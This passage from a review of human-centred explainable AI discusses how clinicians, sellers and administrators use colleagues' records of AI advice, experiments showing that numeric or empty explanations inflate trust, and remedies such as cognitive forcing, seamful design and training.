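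The wish to question the source of advice therefore appears outside medicine too, though there is less evidence for the pathologists' more specific questions, such as who labeled the training data. Yu and colleagues asked why people use or avoid AI, and the answers included concerns that no description of a model could resolve. The four factors they identified are the person's background, their view of the AI, the consequences for them, and the effects on others. One public-sector participant used AI for brainstorming but believed in writing everything personally. A participant in law said it had become "a little shameful" to use ChatGPT for legal work.

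Adoption also varied by task within a profession. Like journalists and public officials, lawyers used AI to search and organize documents, but unlike the other two groups, they avoided using it to tailor messages to particular readers. A profession's general attitude to AI cannot explain this difference. The legal findings come from only two people, one of them mainly a researcher, so they are more useful as examples than as evidence about lawyers in general.

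### Is an AI system like a colleague or a drug?

Experts may approach an unfamiliar tool with the questions they already know how to ask. The pathologists in *Hello AI*, for example, compared the AI to a colleague's second opinion. Such comparisons can produce good questions, but they can also lead people to ask for information that will not help them later.

The comparison with a colleague works best for standards and tendencies, since a model, like a person, can grade severely. It also offers a reply to the demand that AI explain everything. In *How, for whom, and in what contexts will artificial intelligence be adopted in pathology?*, an interview study of 25 pathologists, one participant observed that experienced pathologists often recognize a disease from the overall picture, while juniors go through the features one by one. People accept a senior colleague's judgment of the overall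 picture because they know the colleague's record and can ask about a doubtful case.

The comparison with a colleague works less well for competence. If a colleague grades difficult biopsies well, we can reasonably expect her not to divide a gland in half, but the same inference about a model could be wrong. *What Works Where and How for Uptake and Impact of Artificial Intelligence in Pathology*, a literature review, notes the argument that a person and an AI system can do better together because their errors are not strongly correlated. This is an advantage over asking a colleague who makes the same mistakes, but the person still has to recognize which of the two is wrong.

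Clinicians also differ in how they compare an AI system's expertise with their own. In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, participants who checked skin for melanoma sometimes used AI as a second opinion when they were unsure. Some compared it to someone with more expertise, others to a peer or a less expert colleague. These comparisons imply very different responses when the AI and the clinician disagree. A human colleague can also share responsibility for a decision, and the clinicians interviewed by Röber and colleagues worried about taking responsibility for decisions made with AI, even if they trusted the system.

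Another approach is to treat an AI system like a drug. Doctors prescribe many drugs without knowing exactly how they work, relying on tests and on a label that states whom the drug is for and when not to use it. Mingels and colleagues showed participants Model Facts, a compact summary of an AI system based on the boxes that list a drug's benefits and risks for patients. Participants liked its first page more than the other formats they saw, but it left out the size of the training data and which patients the developers had excluded.

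A label of this kind might have prevented the misuse of INFLUENCE. It would help less in deciding when to override a model used as intended, because a prediction helps a patient only if a clinician responds to it well. Clinicians disagreed about how strictly to enforce a label. AI experts suggested that software could block predictions for patients outside the intended group. One clinician objected that some people in their sixties function like people over 80, and wanted to leave the judgment to doctors.

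### What experts request and what helps them later

Experts sometimes seem to ask for one piece of information when another would be more useful. In interviews by Mingels and colleagues, one clinician wanted to know how many patients were in the training data to estimate how good the model was. A model trained on a large dataset can still perform poorly at a particular hospital, and testing it on that hospital's own patients would measure this more directly. Clinicians were more concrete in stressing the balance of patient groups in the data after the interviewers showed them a reporting checklist that included it. Mingels and colleagues suspect that many clinicians did not understand AI well enough to state their needs fully, which is partly why they also interviewed AI experts.

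In the onboarding case study, pathologists asked about the model's weaknesses, but the advice they found most useful was about a weakness of their own. They could not have asked for it directly, because neither they nor the developers knew about that weakness until the pathologists' request led the team to compare people with the model. Asking about the model's objective also led the developers to reduce the number of missed tumors, which could benefit even a pathologist who never read the slides.

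*Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong, 2026) reports interviews with 10 AI experts and 11 radiologists in Thailand who had used AI to read chest X-rays daily for four years. Several radiologists said they routinely read the X-ray and formed an opinion before looking at the AI's output, then returned to the image to check any differences. They had learned where their systems tended to go wrong, for example by mistaking a nipple shadow or a monitoring lead for disease, and checked those findings more carefully.

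Even with experience, the radiologists still wanted to know the systems' accuracy and limits. But they cared more about information on the case at hand, especially a heatmap showing where the suspected abnormality was and how confident the system was in it. They also wanted a quick way to report repeated errors. The interviewers had asked specifically about heatmaps, confidence and feedback, which probably made these needs more prominent. The study also did not follow the same people from their first day, so it cannot show that their needs had changed. Studies that observed clinicians using a working system provide more evidence of what they do with such information.

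The radiologists had learned about their systems' mistakes through years of daily use. A new colleague would start without this knowledge unless someone wrote it down or passed it on.

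## Design scenarios that show how colleagues used the AI's advice

People who use an AI system every day learn where it tends to go wrong, but this knowledge is hard to pass on. In *Expanding Explainability*, Ehsan, Liao and colleagues (2021) proposed showing users, next to each recommendation, how other people had used and judged the system's earlier outputs. They called this social transparency. They studied the idea with a design scenario, showing people pictures of an imagined tool and asking what they would do with it.

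### Where the 4W came from

Designers of software for groups had worked on a similar problem for years. In a shared office, people can see who is busy and who has gone home, and adjust their behavior. Online, they lose most of these cues. Under Thomas Erickson and Wendy Kellogg's principle of social translucence, digital systems should make people's presence and activity visible so that users can apply the social rules they already know. Carl Gutwin and colleagues identified what members of a scattered team need to know about one another, which they called group awareness. For past work, this includes who did what, where, when and how. Colleen Stuart and colleagues later used the term "social transparency" for online networks in which people can also observe exchanges between others.

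Ehsan and colleagues applied the term to AI systems. They held four workshops with 21 people from eight technology companies who used such systems or had a stake in them. The workshops started from written scenarios about cybersecurity, hiring, healthcare and sales, in which a user wonders whether to accept an AI recommendation. Participants drew mock-ups of the screen and discussed what they would want to know about the system's other users. Their ideas converged on the "4W": who did what with the AI's output, when, and why. Of these, only "why" was missing from the group-awareness list. Participants wanted colleagues to answer it in free text, because a fixed menu of reasons would lose the details of a decision.

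The nurse in the hospital example from the first section could not see how colleagues had responded to earlier flags. A 4W record might show her that a senior nurse on the night shift (who) dismissed a flag (what) last Tuesday (when) because the patient was on dialysis and always had abnormal laboratory results (why).

### An imagined sale, block by block

The interview study used a sales scenario because people from other fields could easily follow it. Participants played a salesperson who had to offer a client, Scout Inc., a price for access-management software. The interviewer revealed the screen in five blocks:

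1. The AI system recommended a price of $100 and listed the features behind it, such as the product's cost and the seller's quota. Participants named the price they would offer and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 10.
2. A summary showed how many teammates had received such a recommendation and how many had sold at the recommended price. According to Ehsan and Riedl (2024), in *Explainable AI Reloaded*, which also proposes social transparency for language models, more than 65% had rejected the AI's price.
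3. The first colleague's record gave a name, photo and job title, the date, whether the colleague had accepted the AI's price, whether the sale had succeeded, and a comment explaining the decision.
4. A second colleague's record followed in the same format.
5. The third record came from Jess, a director, who had sold the product at a loss because of budget cuts during the pandemic.

Participants then gave their reactions, a final price and a new confidence rating. Pilot interviews had shown that the whole screen was too much to take in at once, so the researchers limited it to three colleagues and revealed it in stages.

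The 29 interviewees came from six companies, and most worked in cybersecurity, healthcare or other fields outside sales. After seeing the colleagues' records, 26 of them lowered their price and 24 became more confident.

| | AI recommendation only | With colleagues' records |
|---|---|---|
| Mean price | $110.7 | $73.8 |
| Standard deviation of prices | $57.2 | $15.8 |
| Mean confidence (out of 10) | 6.4 | 8.3 |
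| Standard deviation of confidence | 1.7 | 0.9 |

The standard deviation measures how widely the answers vary, so the final prices were much closer together as well as lower.

Participants also ranked the 4W by importance. "What" came first (mean rank 1.90), barely ahead of "why" (1.97), while "who" (3.03) and "when" (3.10) were well behind. Participants wanted to see the outcome first and read the reasons if the outcome looked interesting. The ranking stayed the same when they considered their own fields. They may have underestimated the influence of "who", though, because several said that the director's discount gave them permission to offer one too.

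### Three levels of context

Ehsan and colleagues concluded from the interviews that the records reveal context at three levels: the technology, the decision and the organization.

At the technology level, users see what the AI has recommended before and how people responded. One designer called this "a reality check" on a system that had looked reliable. Users can also come to trust the AI because they trust a colleague, as when a security analyst follows a recommendation because a senior analyst once did. This is quicker than learning how the system performs, but it works only if the senior analyst had good reasons.

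The decision level concerns what participants called crew knowledge, a team's unwritten experience of its work. It includes facts the model does not consider, such as a client's loyalty to another supplier. Colleagues' records also let people compare cases. One seller noticed that the client had since started to grow, and argued for raising the price back toward the more profitable one. He had evidently read the reasons instead of just copying the discounts.

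Records of past decisions can also make it easier to disagree with the AI. Most participants' employers required them to use AI systems, and rejecting a recommendation could mean paperwork and a manual review. A security analyst said knowing of even one colleague who had done something similar "distributes the risk."

At the organizational level, the records show what a company permits and values. Participants inferred from the director's discount that keeping a customer could matter more than the profit on one sale. They also saw whom they could call for advice. One analyst thought the comments would be extremely useful for investigating an attack afterward.

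Some of the most convincing evidence that people want to know how colleagues used an AI's advice came from what they were already doing at work. A senior seller said he could use his company's pricing tool only because other sellers had given him background information. One cybersecurity team kept a timeline of false alarms by hand, and members of another asked each other by instant message what they had done with the AI's alerts. These people were already spending time on makeshift forms of social transparency, which is better evidence of a need than a favorable reaction to a mock-up.

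#### Is this still an explanation?

Many participants, including some who built explainable systems, were surprised to hear colleagues' comments described as part of explainability. Ehsan and colleagues define an explanation broadly as an answer to a "why" question. Here the user's question is why they should accept the recommendation, and the director's comment helps answer it.

However, the comment does not explain why the model chose $100. A developer looking for a fault would still need to examine the model itself, and colleagues can be wrong about how it works. Ehsan et al. suggest keeping the technical explanation visibly separate from the social information. Users could then tell whether they were relying on the model or on a colleague.

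This separation would matter even more if a company trained the AI on colleagues' comments, as participants also suggested. The AI might then repeat a colleague's opinion, and a user who saw both could mistake them for two independent judgments.

### Were the new prices better?

The study shows that participants took the records into account, but it cannot show that they made better decisions. Every participant named a price twice, and no control group received more time or more technical detail instead of the records. Participants also talked through their reasoning with an interviewer before giving their final answers, which could have raised their confidence on its own.

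The researchers invented the colleagues and their comments, drawing on the workshops. Much of the information suggested a lower price, since most teammates had rejected the AI's price and a director had sold at a loss. Participants who lowered their price were responding sensibly to what they read. If the colleagues had sold easily at $130, many participants might have raised their price and felt just as confident.

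There was also no correct price, because the client was imaginary. Suppose the software costs $50 to supply. A sale at $100 earns $50 and a sale at $74 earns $24, so the discount pays only if it more than doubles the chance of a sale or keeps a client who will buy more later. The participants could not find out whether it would do either, though a real seller might.

The narrower spread of prices is also less informative than it appears, because one extreme bid in a group of 29 can account for most of the standard deviation. If 28 people had offered $100 and one $410, the mean would have been $110.7 and the standard deviation about $58, almost the same as the reported figures. We therefore cannot tell from the mean and standard deviation alone whether the participants disagreed widely at first or nearly all started close to the AI's price.

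If the participants did disagree widely at first, shared knowledge could have led them to agree, since they all learned about the same budget cuts and people with the same facts often reach similar conclusions. But herding would also produce agreement, with participants moving toward the majority or the director without weighing the reasons.

An experiment could separate these explanations by showing one group colleagues' decisions without their reasons, and another group the reasons without names or totals. If prices converged just as much in the first group, conformity would be the more likely cause. If they converged only in the second group, that would suggest the content of the comments was responsible. The distinction matters because a team that reads the same misleading comment can make the same mistake on every sale, whereas sellers working alone would probably make different mistakes.

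Ehsan and colleagues used the prices mainly to guide their analysis of the interviews, and do not present them as a test of social transparency. They describe their findings as "formative instead of evaluative", meaning that the study was supposed to develop the idea. An invented scenario worked well for that purpose because it revealed problems before any company had built the feature.

### Risks that the participants foresaw

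The most prominent worry about bias was that users would follow the group. Participants also expected people to give too much weight to a senior colleague or a friend. One human resources manager was hesitant to use social transparency in hiring, where groupthink and selective use of comments could do more harm than in sales.

Shared responsibility could make this worse. In The Gradient's *Towards Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Ehsan writes that social transparency replaced "individual vulnerability" with "distributed accountability" among analysts who feared punishment for the AI's mistakes. Distributed accountability could give an analyst the courage to reject bad advice, but it could equally make a bad decision feel safe because several colleagues had made it before.

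#### Privacy and surveillance

The analyst who praised the comments as a record for investigations also warned of "a dark side to this" in companies that like to monitor their staff. An entry that helps a colleague make a decision can also help a manager build a case against the person who wrote it. Employees who expect this may write less candidly, which would make the records less useful.

Most salespeople accepted full visibility, while many participants from healthcare and government services objected to names and photos. Some suggested showing only a job title or combining the records into totals. Either would protect people better, but readers could no longer call the colleague to ask for more detail. Totals would also remove colleagues' reasons and show only what the majority chose, which is the information most likely to encourage herding.

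#### Old comments and missing ones

A comment can become misleading when circumstances change. The director's discount made sense during a budget crisis, but a seller who copied it two years later might charge less than necessary. The date helps users notice such changes, but they may not know that the AI has changed too. Suppose a hospital's model flagged patients at a threshold of 1.0, and a nurse wrote that its flags were almost always serious. If the hospital later lowered the threshold to 0.7, the comment would remain on the screen although many flags now concerned healthier patients. Ehsan and colleagues recommend marking records from earlier versions of the model.

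The system also depends on people writing comments that mostly benefit others. A designer who had worked with oncologists said it was hard to get feedback from them because they had so little time. The results were more hopeful at the sales company from the earlier case study, where Ehsan and colleagues asked sellers to explain borderline decisions in about the length of a tweet. The shared spreadsheet had more than 400 entries within a week. Keeping the explanations short and asking only about borderline decisions probably helped, although one week does not show that sellers would keep writing them.

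A record limited to borderline cases also omits the routine recommendations that turned out well, so its readers may trust the AI too little. A record open to all cases could have the same problem if people are more likely to comment when something surprises them.

Too many comments would also be a problem. The scenario had three, but a busy team could produce hundreds. Participants suggested summaries and statistics, and Ehsan and colleagues proposed letting users filter the records. The sellers dealt with the problem themselves by adding "+1" to comments they considered useful. Such votes can bring a good comment to the top, but they also show readers the crowd's opinion before readers have formed their own.

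### Later tests with administrators, sellers and programmers

Soroko, Savino and colleagues tested the idea with 12 system administrators in *Social Transparency in Network Monitoring and Security Systems* (2023). Each saw two versions of an alert in which an imaginary AI firewall had detected a new connection to an unknown device and recommended allowing it to continue. One version also showed what other administrators had supposedly done when the AI made the same recommendation before. Participants answered questions about how much they trusted the system, what they would do and how confident they were. The 2021 study had not asked people to rate their trust.

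Most participants reacted favorably to the colleagues' records, and one said they helped him decide. They found the records especially useful where the firewall itself gave little information, as it did in the version without the records. More technical detail might have met part of the same need, since participants also asked for the connection history and data about the devices involved.

The administrators mentioned colleagues more often than any other source of help, but they consulted people whose expertise they knew and doubted comments from people they could not judge. Some wanted a voting system like those on programming forums. Participants also objected that the mock-up didn't make clear what counted as a "similar" situation. One wanted to find every earlier decision about the same range of network addresses, not "a giant list of things" of unknown relevance.

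This objection applies to social transparency in general. Someone has to decide which past cases to show, and that choice can shape the user's decision as much as the comments do. The similar-example explanations in the first section had the same problem. Colleagues' records add another, because two cases can look identical in the data but differ in the circumstances that led to the decision.

Soroko and colleagues let participants compare the alert with and without the records, which is better than showing everyone the same sequence. But participants' trust, confidence and choice of action don't show whether they chose correctly. Ten of the 12 participants had no experience with automated AI-based systems, so their answers describe what they expected from such a tool.

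In real work at the sales company, use of the pricing tool rose from 10% to 87%. Each sale was worth $500,000 to $2 million, so even slightly better pricing could have earned the company a lot of money. Ehsan and colleagues reported how many sellers used the tool and what they thought of it, but not whether the sellers won more contracts or set more profitable prices.

#### Strangers who use the same coding tool

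Programmers have long compared tools in online communities, and they do the same with AI systems that write code. *It would work for me too* (2022) draws on interviews with 17 developers, who made sense of these tools partly through experiences that other people had shared. The researchers then held 11 sessions with mock-ups that added community information (usage statistics, votes and other users' job titles) to GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Reactions were divided, and some participants worried about privacy.

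A community of this kind can be much larger than a sales team, but its members know less about each other's work. A suggestion that hundreds of strangers accepted may still fail in a program with unusual requirements. A developer can reasonably infer that it will work for them too only if the other users had a similar problem. A comment that describes the problem would help a developer judge this better than a count of acceptances.

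Other people's experience also addresses only part of what trust depends on. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) interviewed 17 developers for *Investigating and Designing for Trust in AI-powered Code Generation Tools* and found that their trust depended on a tool's perceived ability, integrity and benevolence. Votes on a suggestion mainly concern ability. A developer could not learn from them what the company behind the tool does with the code it receives, for example.

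None of these studies measured whether information about other users led to better decisions. Programming would be a good setting for studying this because researchers can test whether a code suggestion works. They could show the community's votes to one group of programmers but not another, then count how many correct and faulty suggestions each group accepted. If some faulty suggestions had high vote counts, the experiment would also show how readily programmers accept faulty code when others have endorsed it.

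## Experiments on explanations that earn trust they do not deserve

Both colleagues' endorsements and explanations of the algorithm can lead people to accept faulty advice. *Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021) introduced the term "explainability pitfall" for a harmful effect of an explanation that its designer neither intended nor foresaw. Users might trust a system too much, misjudge what it can do, or rely too heavily on one form of explanation, such as numbers.

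### Pitfalls and dark patterns

A dark pattern is designed to trick users, while a pitfall misleads them unintentionally. If a lender writes a soothing but empty explanation to discourage complaints, that is a dark pattern, but the same text is a pitfall if the lender wrote it in good faith and applicants stop questioning its decisions. Applicants see the same screen either way, so they cannot tell which it is. Ehsan and Riedl also warn that people can exploit a pitfall once they know about it, and that good intentions do not excuse designers who fail to look for one.

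*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) lists seven faults that can make an explanation harmful, with examples from credit scoring. Some can occur without bad intent. An explanation may cite stable employment when the model does not use it, or an approximate version of SHAP may identify different features as important when run twice on the same case. An explanation can also reveal private information or be too complicated for its reader.

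A cherry-picked explanation can be true of the model and still deceive, so a test of faithfulness would not expose the deception. In their example, a bank tells a rejected applicant that she would have received the loan with a higher income, ten more years in her job and a smaller loan request, but deliberately leaves out that she would also have received it if she were a man.

A company could also have a financial reason to choose one true explanation over another. In *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities*, Greene, Martens and colleagues (2023) propose a business that sells advertising next to explanations. A job applicant might learn that she would have got an interview if she knew Python, and see an advertisement for a Python course. Advertisers would bid more for some counterfactual explanations of a decision than for others. The company could also add unnecessary features to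 an explanation to raise its price, which Greene and colleagues call a "spam explanation." They also see benefits in the business, since the income might persuade more companies to explain their decisions.

### Three robots that acted identically

Ehsan and Riedl took their main example of a pitfall from an experiment later published in full in *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024). The experiment compared 96 American undergraduates taking an AI course with 83 people from an online labor platform who had no knowledge of programming or AI. The students had already taken exams on reinforcement learning, the method behind the robots in the study.

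Participants imagined that they were stranded on another planet and depended on robots to fetch food across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. They watched six videos of three robots, which succeeded and failed with exactly the same moves. Only the accompanying text differed:

- The reason-giving robot explained each move in everyday language, using the same kind of generated rationale as the *Frogger* studies.
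- The action-stating robot announced its move, for example "I will move right," without a reason.
- The number robot displayed Q-values without labels.

A Q-value is the robot's learned estimate of how much reward it will eventually collect if it takes a certain action in its current situation. The robot calculates one for each available action and takes the action with the highest value. Participants did not know what the numbers were or which number belonged to which action.

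Even with labels, Q-values would not have shown why one move was better than another. Suppose reaching the food earns 10 points, each step loses 1, and falling into the lava loses 10. A safe three-step route has a value of 10 − 3 = 7. A single step with a 90% chance of reaching the food and a 10% chance of ending in the lava has a value of 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (−11) = 7. Because the two values are the same, a person looking at them cannot tell that one of the moves might destroy the robot.

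#### How the two groups ranked the robots

Participants ranked the robots, without ties, on how understandable, intelligent and friendly they seemed, how much confidence they inspired, and how willing participants were to give them a second chance after a failure. Across both groups, the reason-giving robot's odds of a higher rank were 5.5 times those of the action-stating robot, whose odds were 2.66 times those of the number robot.

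The students preferred the reason-giving robot to both others on all five points. People without AI knowledge clearly preferred it to the action-stating robot only for friendliness. The groups differed more over the other two robots:

| | Action-stating robot: odds of a higher rank from people without AI knowledge, relative to students | Number robot: odds of a higher rank from students, relative to people without AI knowledge |
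|---|---|---|
| All five points | 1.99 | 2.15 |
| Confidence | 2.00 | 2.05 |
| Friendliness | 2.83 | 2.29 (not significant) |
| Intelligence | 1.96 | 1.55 (not significant) |
| Second chance | 1.97 | 2.67 |
| Understandability | 3.09 | 8.77 |

An odds ratio of 2.15 compares odds, so it does not mean that 2.15 times as many students favored the numbers. For instance, if 20% of people without AI knowledge had ranked the number robot above last place, about 35% of students would have done so. The two columns also largely describe the same difference. Both groups ranked the reason-giving robot about equally high, so students who ranked the number robot higher usually had to rank the action-stating robot lower.

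The students found the number robot harder to understand than the action-stating robot, yet they ranked it as more intelligent. Intelligence was the only point on which either group ranked the number robot higher. People without AI knowledge showed no clear preference on intelligence and favored the action-stating robot on every other point.

#### Why people put faith in the numbers

The students associated mathematics with logic. One wrote that math had "an aura of intelligence." Another preferred the number robot because its calculations were at least visible, but admitted not understanding the method. Many also expected to use the numbers later to find faults, and one explained that "you can manipulate numbers," unlike language. A small minority worked out that the robot chose the action with the highest value, and even fewer guessed that the values were related to rewards.

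Some people without AI knowledge trusted the numbers because they could not understand them. "Because I could not understand [its] output, I deemed it to be intelligent," one wrote. Others thought numbers were more precise than words. Unexpectedly, the action-stating robot's sentences also reassured people without AI knowledge that the robot was doing what it had announced.

Ehsan and colleagues call the faith in numbers unwarranted because the Q-values could not support the uses people imagined for them. The students' hope of finding faults was somewhat reasonable, though, because labeled values would show where the robot had overrated a move. The researchers also suggest letting users open the Q-values behind a sentence.

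Participants' confidence in the reason-giving robot is open to a similar objection. All three robots chose their moves by Q-values, but only the number robot displayed them. The reason-giving robot's sentences were plausible but did not record how it made its decisions, and some were jokes, which participants enjoyed. The robots performed identically, so participants had no grounds for trusting one more than another, but the ban on ties forced them to choose.

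#### Rankings and reliance

Participants ranked videos and never had to decide whether to follow a robot's advice, so the experiment shows that the form of an explanation changed people's impressions, but not that it led them to make mistakes. It also cannot show that studying AI caused the difference between the groups. The researchers matched the groups on age and education, but students and online workers may differ in other ways.

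A later experiment, the study of predicted university dropouts described earlier, did measure behavior. Spillner and colleagues looked at cases where the AI disagreed with a participant's correct first choice. Among people without AI experience, text explanations had the highest rate of switching to the wrong answer, at 73.3%. Among people with experience, bar charts had the highest rate, at 59.0%, compared with 36.9% for text. This fits the idea that training in AI makes people more receptive to quantitative displays, though a bar chart is easier to read than a row of unlabeled numbers.

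### Explanations without content

An explanation may increase trust simply because it is given. In an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked people at a library copier to let her go first. When she wanted to copy five pages and gave no reason, 60% agreed. When she added that she had to make copies, which gave them no new information, 93% agreed. When she gave a real reason, that she was in a rush, 94% agreed.

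Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested how empty explanations affect trust, using a mock-up of a nutrition app. Thirty people with a background in information technology planned meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad, but the app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten participants received no explanations, ten received empty ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm," and ten received explanations that mentioned calories and nutritional values and showed how certain the system was.

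| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Felt they understood how it processed the data | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

More people felt they understood the algorithm after an empty explanation than after a real one. A team that evaluated its explanations by asking users whether they understood would not have found out that the empty explanation was worthless.

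The salad choices suggest that empty explanations can affect decisions as well as ratings, but the groups were very small. A split as uneven as four to none would occur about 9% of the time even if the empty explanations had no effect. The text also promised that the recommended meal would give the best result because the algorithm had calculated it, so it was not completely empty. The four people who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have responded to that promise rather than to the form of an explanation.

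Eiband and colleagues recommend including an empty explanation in future experiments as a placebo. If a real explanation increases trust no more than the placebo does, the increase cannot be attributed to its content. They also consider empty text legitimate as a placeholder until an app has enough information about a new user to offer a better explanation.

Empty or false explanations do not always persuade people. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked participants whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, and gave some of them plausible explanations that did not reflect how the AI worked. People who received these "bogus" explanations were less likely to follow the AI, and participants tended to stick to their own intuition. People have opinions about pop songs, so they may find it easier to reject a poor explanation about a song than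 one from an app that calculates their nutritional needs.

### Data scientists who misread their own tools

In the 2020 study *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested whether data scientists would see through a bad explanation, as professionals might be expected to. The study used two popular tools, SHAP and one that displays a generalized additive model. This kind of model calculates a separate curve for each input and adds up the results, so a user can inspect every part of the model on a chart.

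The researchers interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, then built these problems into a census dataset that a model used to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. For example, careless analysts sometimes fill in missing ages with the average. The researchers imitated this by changing the age to 38 for 10% of the high earners, which made predicted income jump at that age.

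Eleven data scientists at a large technology company explored the model with one of the tools while the researchers watched. Only four noticed that something was wrong with the ages. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One saw the peak at 38, was "not sure why" it was there, and decided it "makes sense." Another trusted SHAP because it was publicly available and so "must be doing something right."

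The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw the correct charts. For the others, the researchers rearranged the names of the inputs so that the least important appeared to be the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, which suggests that they paid some attention to what the charts showed. But they were no less willing to deploy the model and no more likely to voice suspicions. Across all groups, about two-thirds of participants considered the model ready for use.

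All participants had access to a tutorial, but few could explain what the charts showed. For the chart of a single prediction, 5.6% accurately described the score axis, and 54.6% did not understand it at all. For the other two kinds of chart, 1.9% described the score axis accurately. People who used the additive model read the charts more accurately and found the work less demanding than those who used SHAP.

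Willingness to use the model is a weak measure of what these participants would do at work, because they could not run their own tests on the data, and one who favored deployment wanted to see how the model would perform in practice. Still, the first group could run tests, and most of them also missed the planted faults.

The survey also complicates the robot experiment's result. Participants who had used machine learning for longer were less willing to deploy the model, and those who used it more in their daily work read the charts more accurately. A student who has just passed an AI exam may be impressed by numbers that someone with years of practice would question. But the two studies used different tasks, and neither followed people as they gained experience.

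### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, found that people misinterpret even simple explanations that are entirely faithful. They showed 200 people four kinds of explanation of models simple enough to read directly. For each explanation, participants judged one statement about something it showed and another about something it did not specify.

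Participants drew the most unsupported conclusions from the explanations they understood best. For example, they understood well what a list of important features showed, but often inferred things it did not show. Participants who drew such conclusions were more confident than those who recognized that the explanation did not provide enough information to decide.

A nurse using the hospital model from the first section could easily make this mistake. If she learns, correctly, that the 70-year-old would not have been flagged without the abnormal laboratory result, she could conclude that the result was the most important factor. But this counterfactual does not rank the factors, and the extra admission added more to the score (0.5) than the laboratory result did (0.3).

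*Explanation Navigator*, the 2026 study of a system that corrects such mistakes, began with interviews about how they arise. Nine people without training in machine learning looked at three explanations of a decision about a credit card limit. Seven treated the features in a counterfactual as the most important ones. All nine made a similar mistake with a curve showing how one applicant's score would change as a single feature varied. They took a steep or distinctive curve as a sign that the feature had mattered a lot for that applicant.

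In the hospital model, the line for earlier admissions is steep because each admission adds 0.5 to the score. The line shows how much another admission would add. It doesn't show how much a patient's existing admissions contribute, which is nothing for a patient with one earlier admission because that is the average number.

*Explanation Navigator* calls such explanations "leaky," by analogy with software that hides its inner workings until a user needs to know about them. A person can read the curve correctly without knowing how the system drew it, but they need to know more to judge whether the curve indicates anything about importance. The participants guessed at what they didn't know.

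More explanations did not solve the problem. When the interviewees saw all three together, they often held on to the one they liked and used the others to confirm what they already believed. A chatbot that gave the right explanation for each question did not reliably correct them either, because it never told them what was wrong with their earlier conclusion.

### Remedies and what they cost

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* divides most attempts to reduce over-reliance into those that encourage people to examine the evidence themselves and those that show how certain the model is. Most remedies that HCXAI researchers have proposed for pitfalls are of the first kind and require time or effort from the user.

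#### Prompts to reflect

A cognitive forcing function interrupts a quick judgment, for example by delaying the system's advice or asking the user why the recommendation could be wrong. Ehsan and colleagues suggest, but did not test, combining such functions with a mixture of words and numbers so that AI students would notice how little the Q-values explain.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment in which cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance. However, people dislike it. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) quotes an earlier finding that when the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they least liked and trusted. A company that chose designs by user satisfaction would therefore tend to reject the ones that best protect users from the AI's mistakes.

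The prompts also take time. If a nurse handles 30 flags in a shift and each prompt takes a minute, she loses half an hour. If nine flags in ten are correct, 27 of those minutes go to advice she could safely have followed. Ehsan and colleagues therefore warn against demanding careful thought all the time. A hospital could reserve prompts for uncertain or high-stakes decisions, but it would then miss cases where the model is confidently wrong.

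Another limitation of prompts is that they are designed for people who accept bad advice because they have not thought about it. Some people follow an AI system to avoid responsibility, as the sales staff and security analysts in earlier sections had reason to do. Asking them to think harder would not change the consequences they face for overriding the system.

Giving people evidence they can check burdens them less than a forced delay. In question-answering games between people and AI systems, *AI, Take the Wheel* found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. Someone still has to check that the evidence supports the answer.

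#### Seamful design

Designers usually try to make software seamless, hiding its complications from the user. Seamful design deliberately shows some of the gaps between what a system is supposed to do and what it does in practice. The idea comes from research on ubiquitous computing, which puts computers into everyday objects and places.

Ehsan and colleagues give the example of a loan officer in South Asia whose AI system learned from North American data. If the officer knows this, she can override the system when it rejects a wealthy farmer whose income comes from sources that were unusual in the training data.

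Neither *Explainability Pitfalls* nor *The Who in XAI* tested seamful design. Research from 2023, cited in *AI, Take the Wheel*, supports it indirectly. That research found that showing people where and why an AI might fail improved their decisions about whether to rely on it more than a general account of its reasoning did. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) likewise found that people accepted fewer wrong answers from a language model when they saw points against each answer as well as for it.

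The loan officer has the extra work of judging whether the mismatch matters for this particular applicant, and she could also use it as an excuse to override a correct rejection. Ehsan and Riedl recognize that showing every gap would distract people, so the designer has to choose which ones to reveal. To do that, someone must already have found the important gaps, but a pitfall is by definition something the designer did not foresee.

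#### Training

Ehsan and Riedl propose "pitfall literacy" programs for designers and users, including exercises where people imagine what could go wrong. *The Who in XAI* also suggests simulations where a robot displays faulty numbers, and examples that show people without AI knowledge that numbers they can't understand can be meaningless. Training takes time away from work, but unlike a prompt, it does not interrupt every decision.

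The effect of training users is still uncertain, and Ehsan and Riedl list how to measure it among their open questions. Written instructions alone do not look promising. Many of the pathologists in Cai and colleagues' study did not mention the main point of their onboarding slides. Most data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study could not explain the charts even after tutorials, though they might have done worse without them. Practice with known failures may work better than reading, but someone has to collect the failures and update them whenever the model changes.

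#### Correcting a misreading in conversation

Of the remedies, the *Explanation Navigator* chatbot has been tested most directly. If a user looking at a curve asked which feature mattered most, the chatbot would explain that the curve only shows the effect of changing one feature, and would then show a feature attribution.

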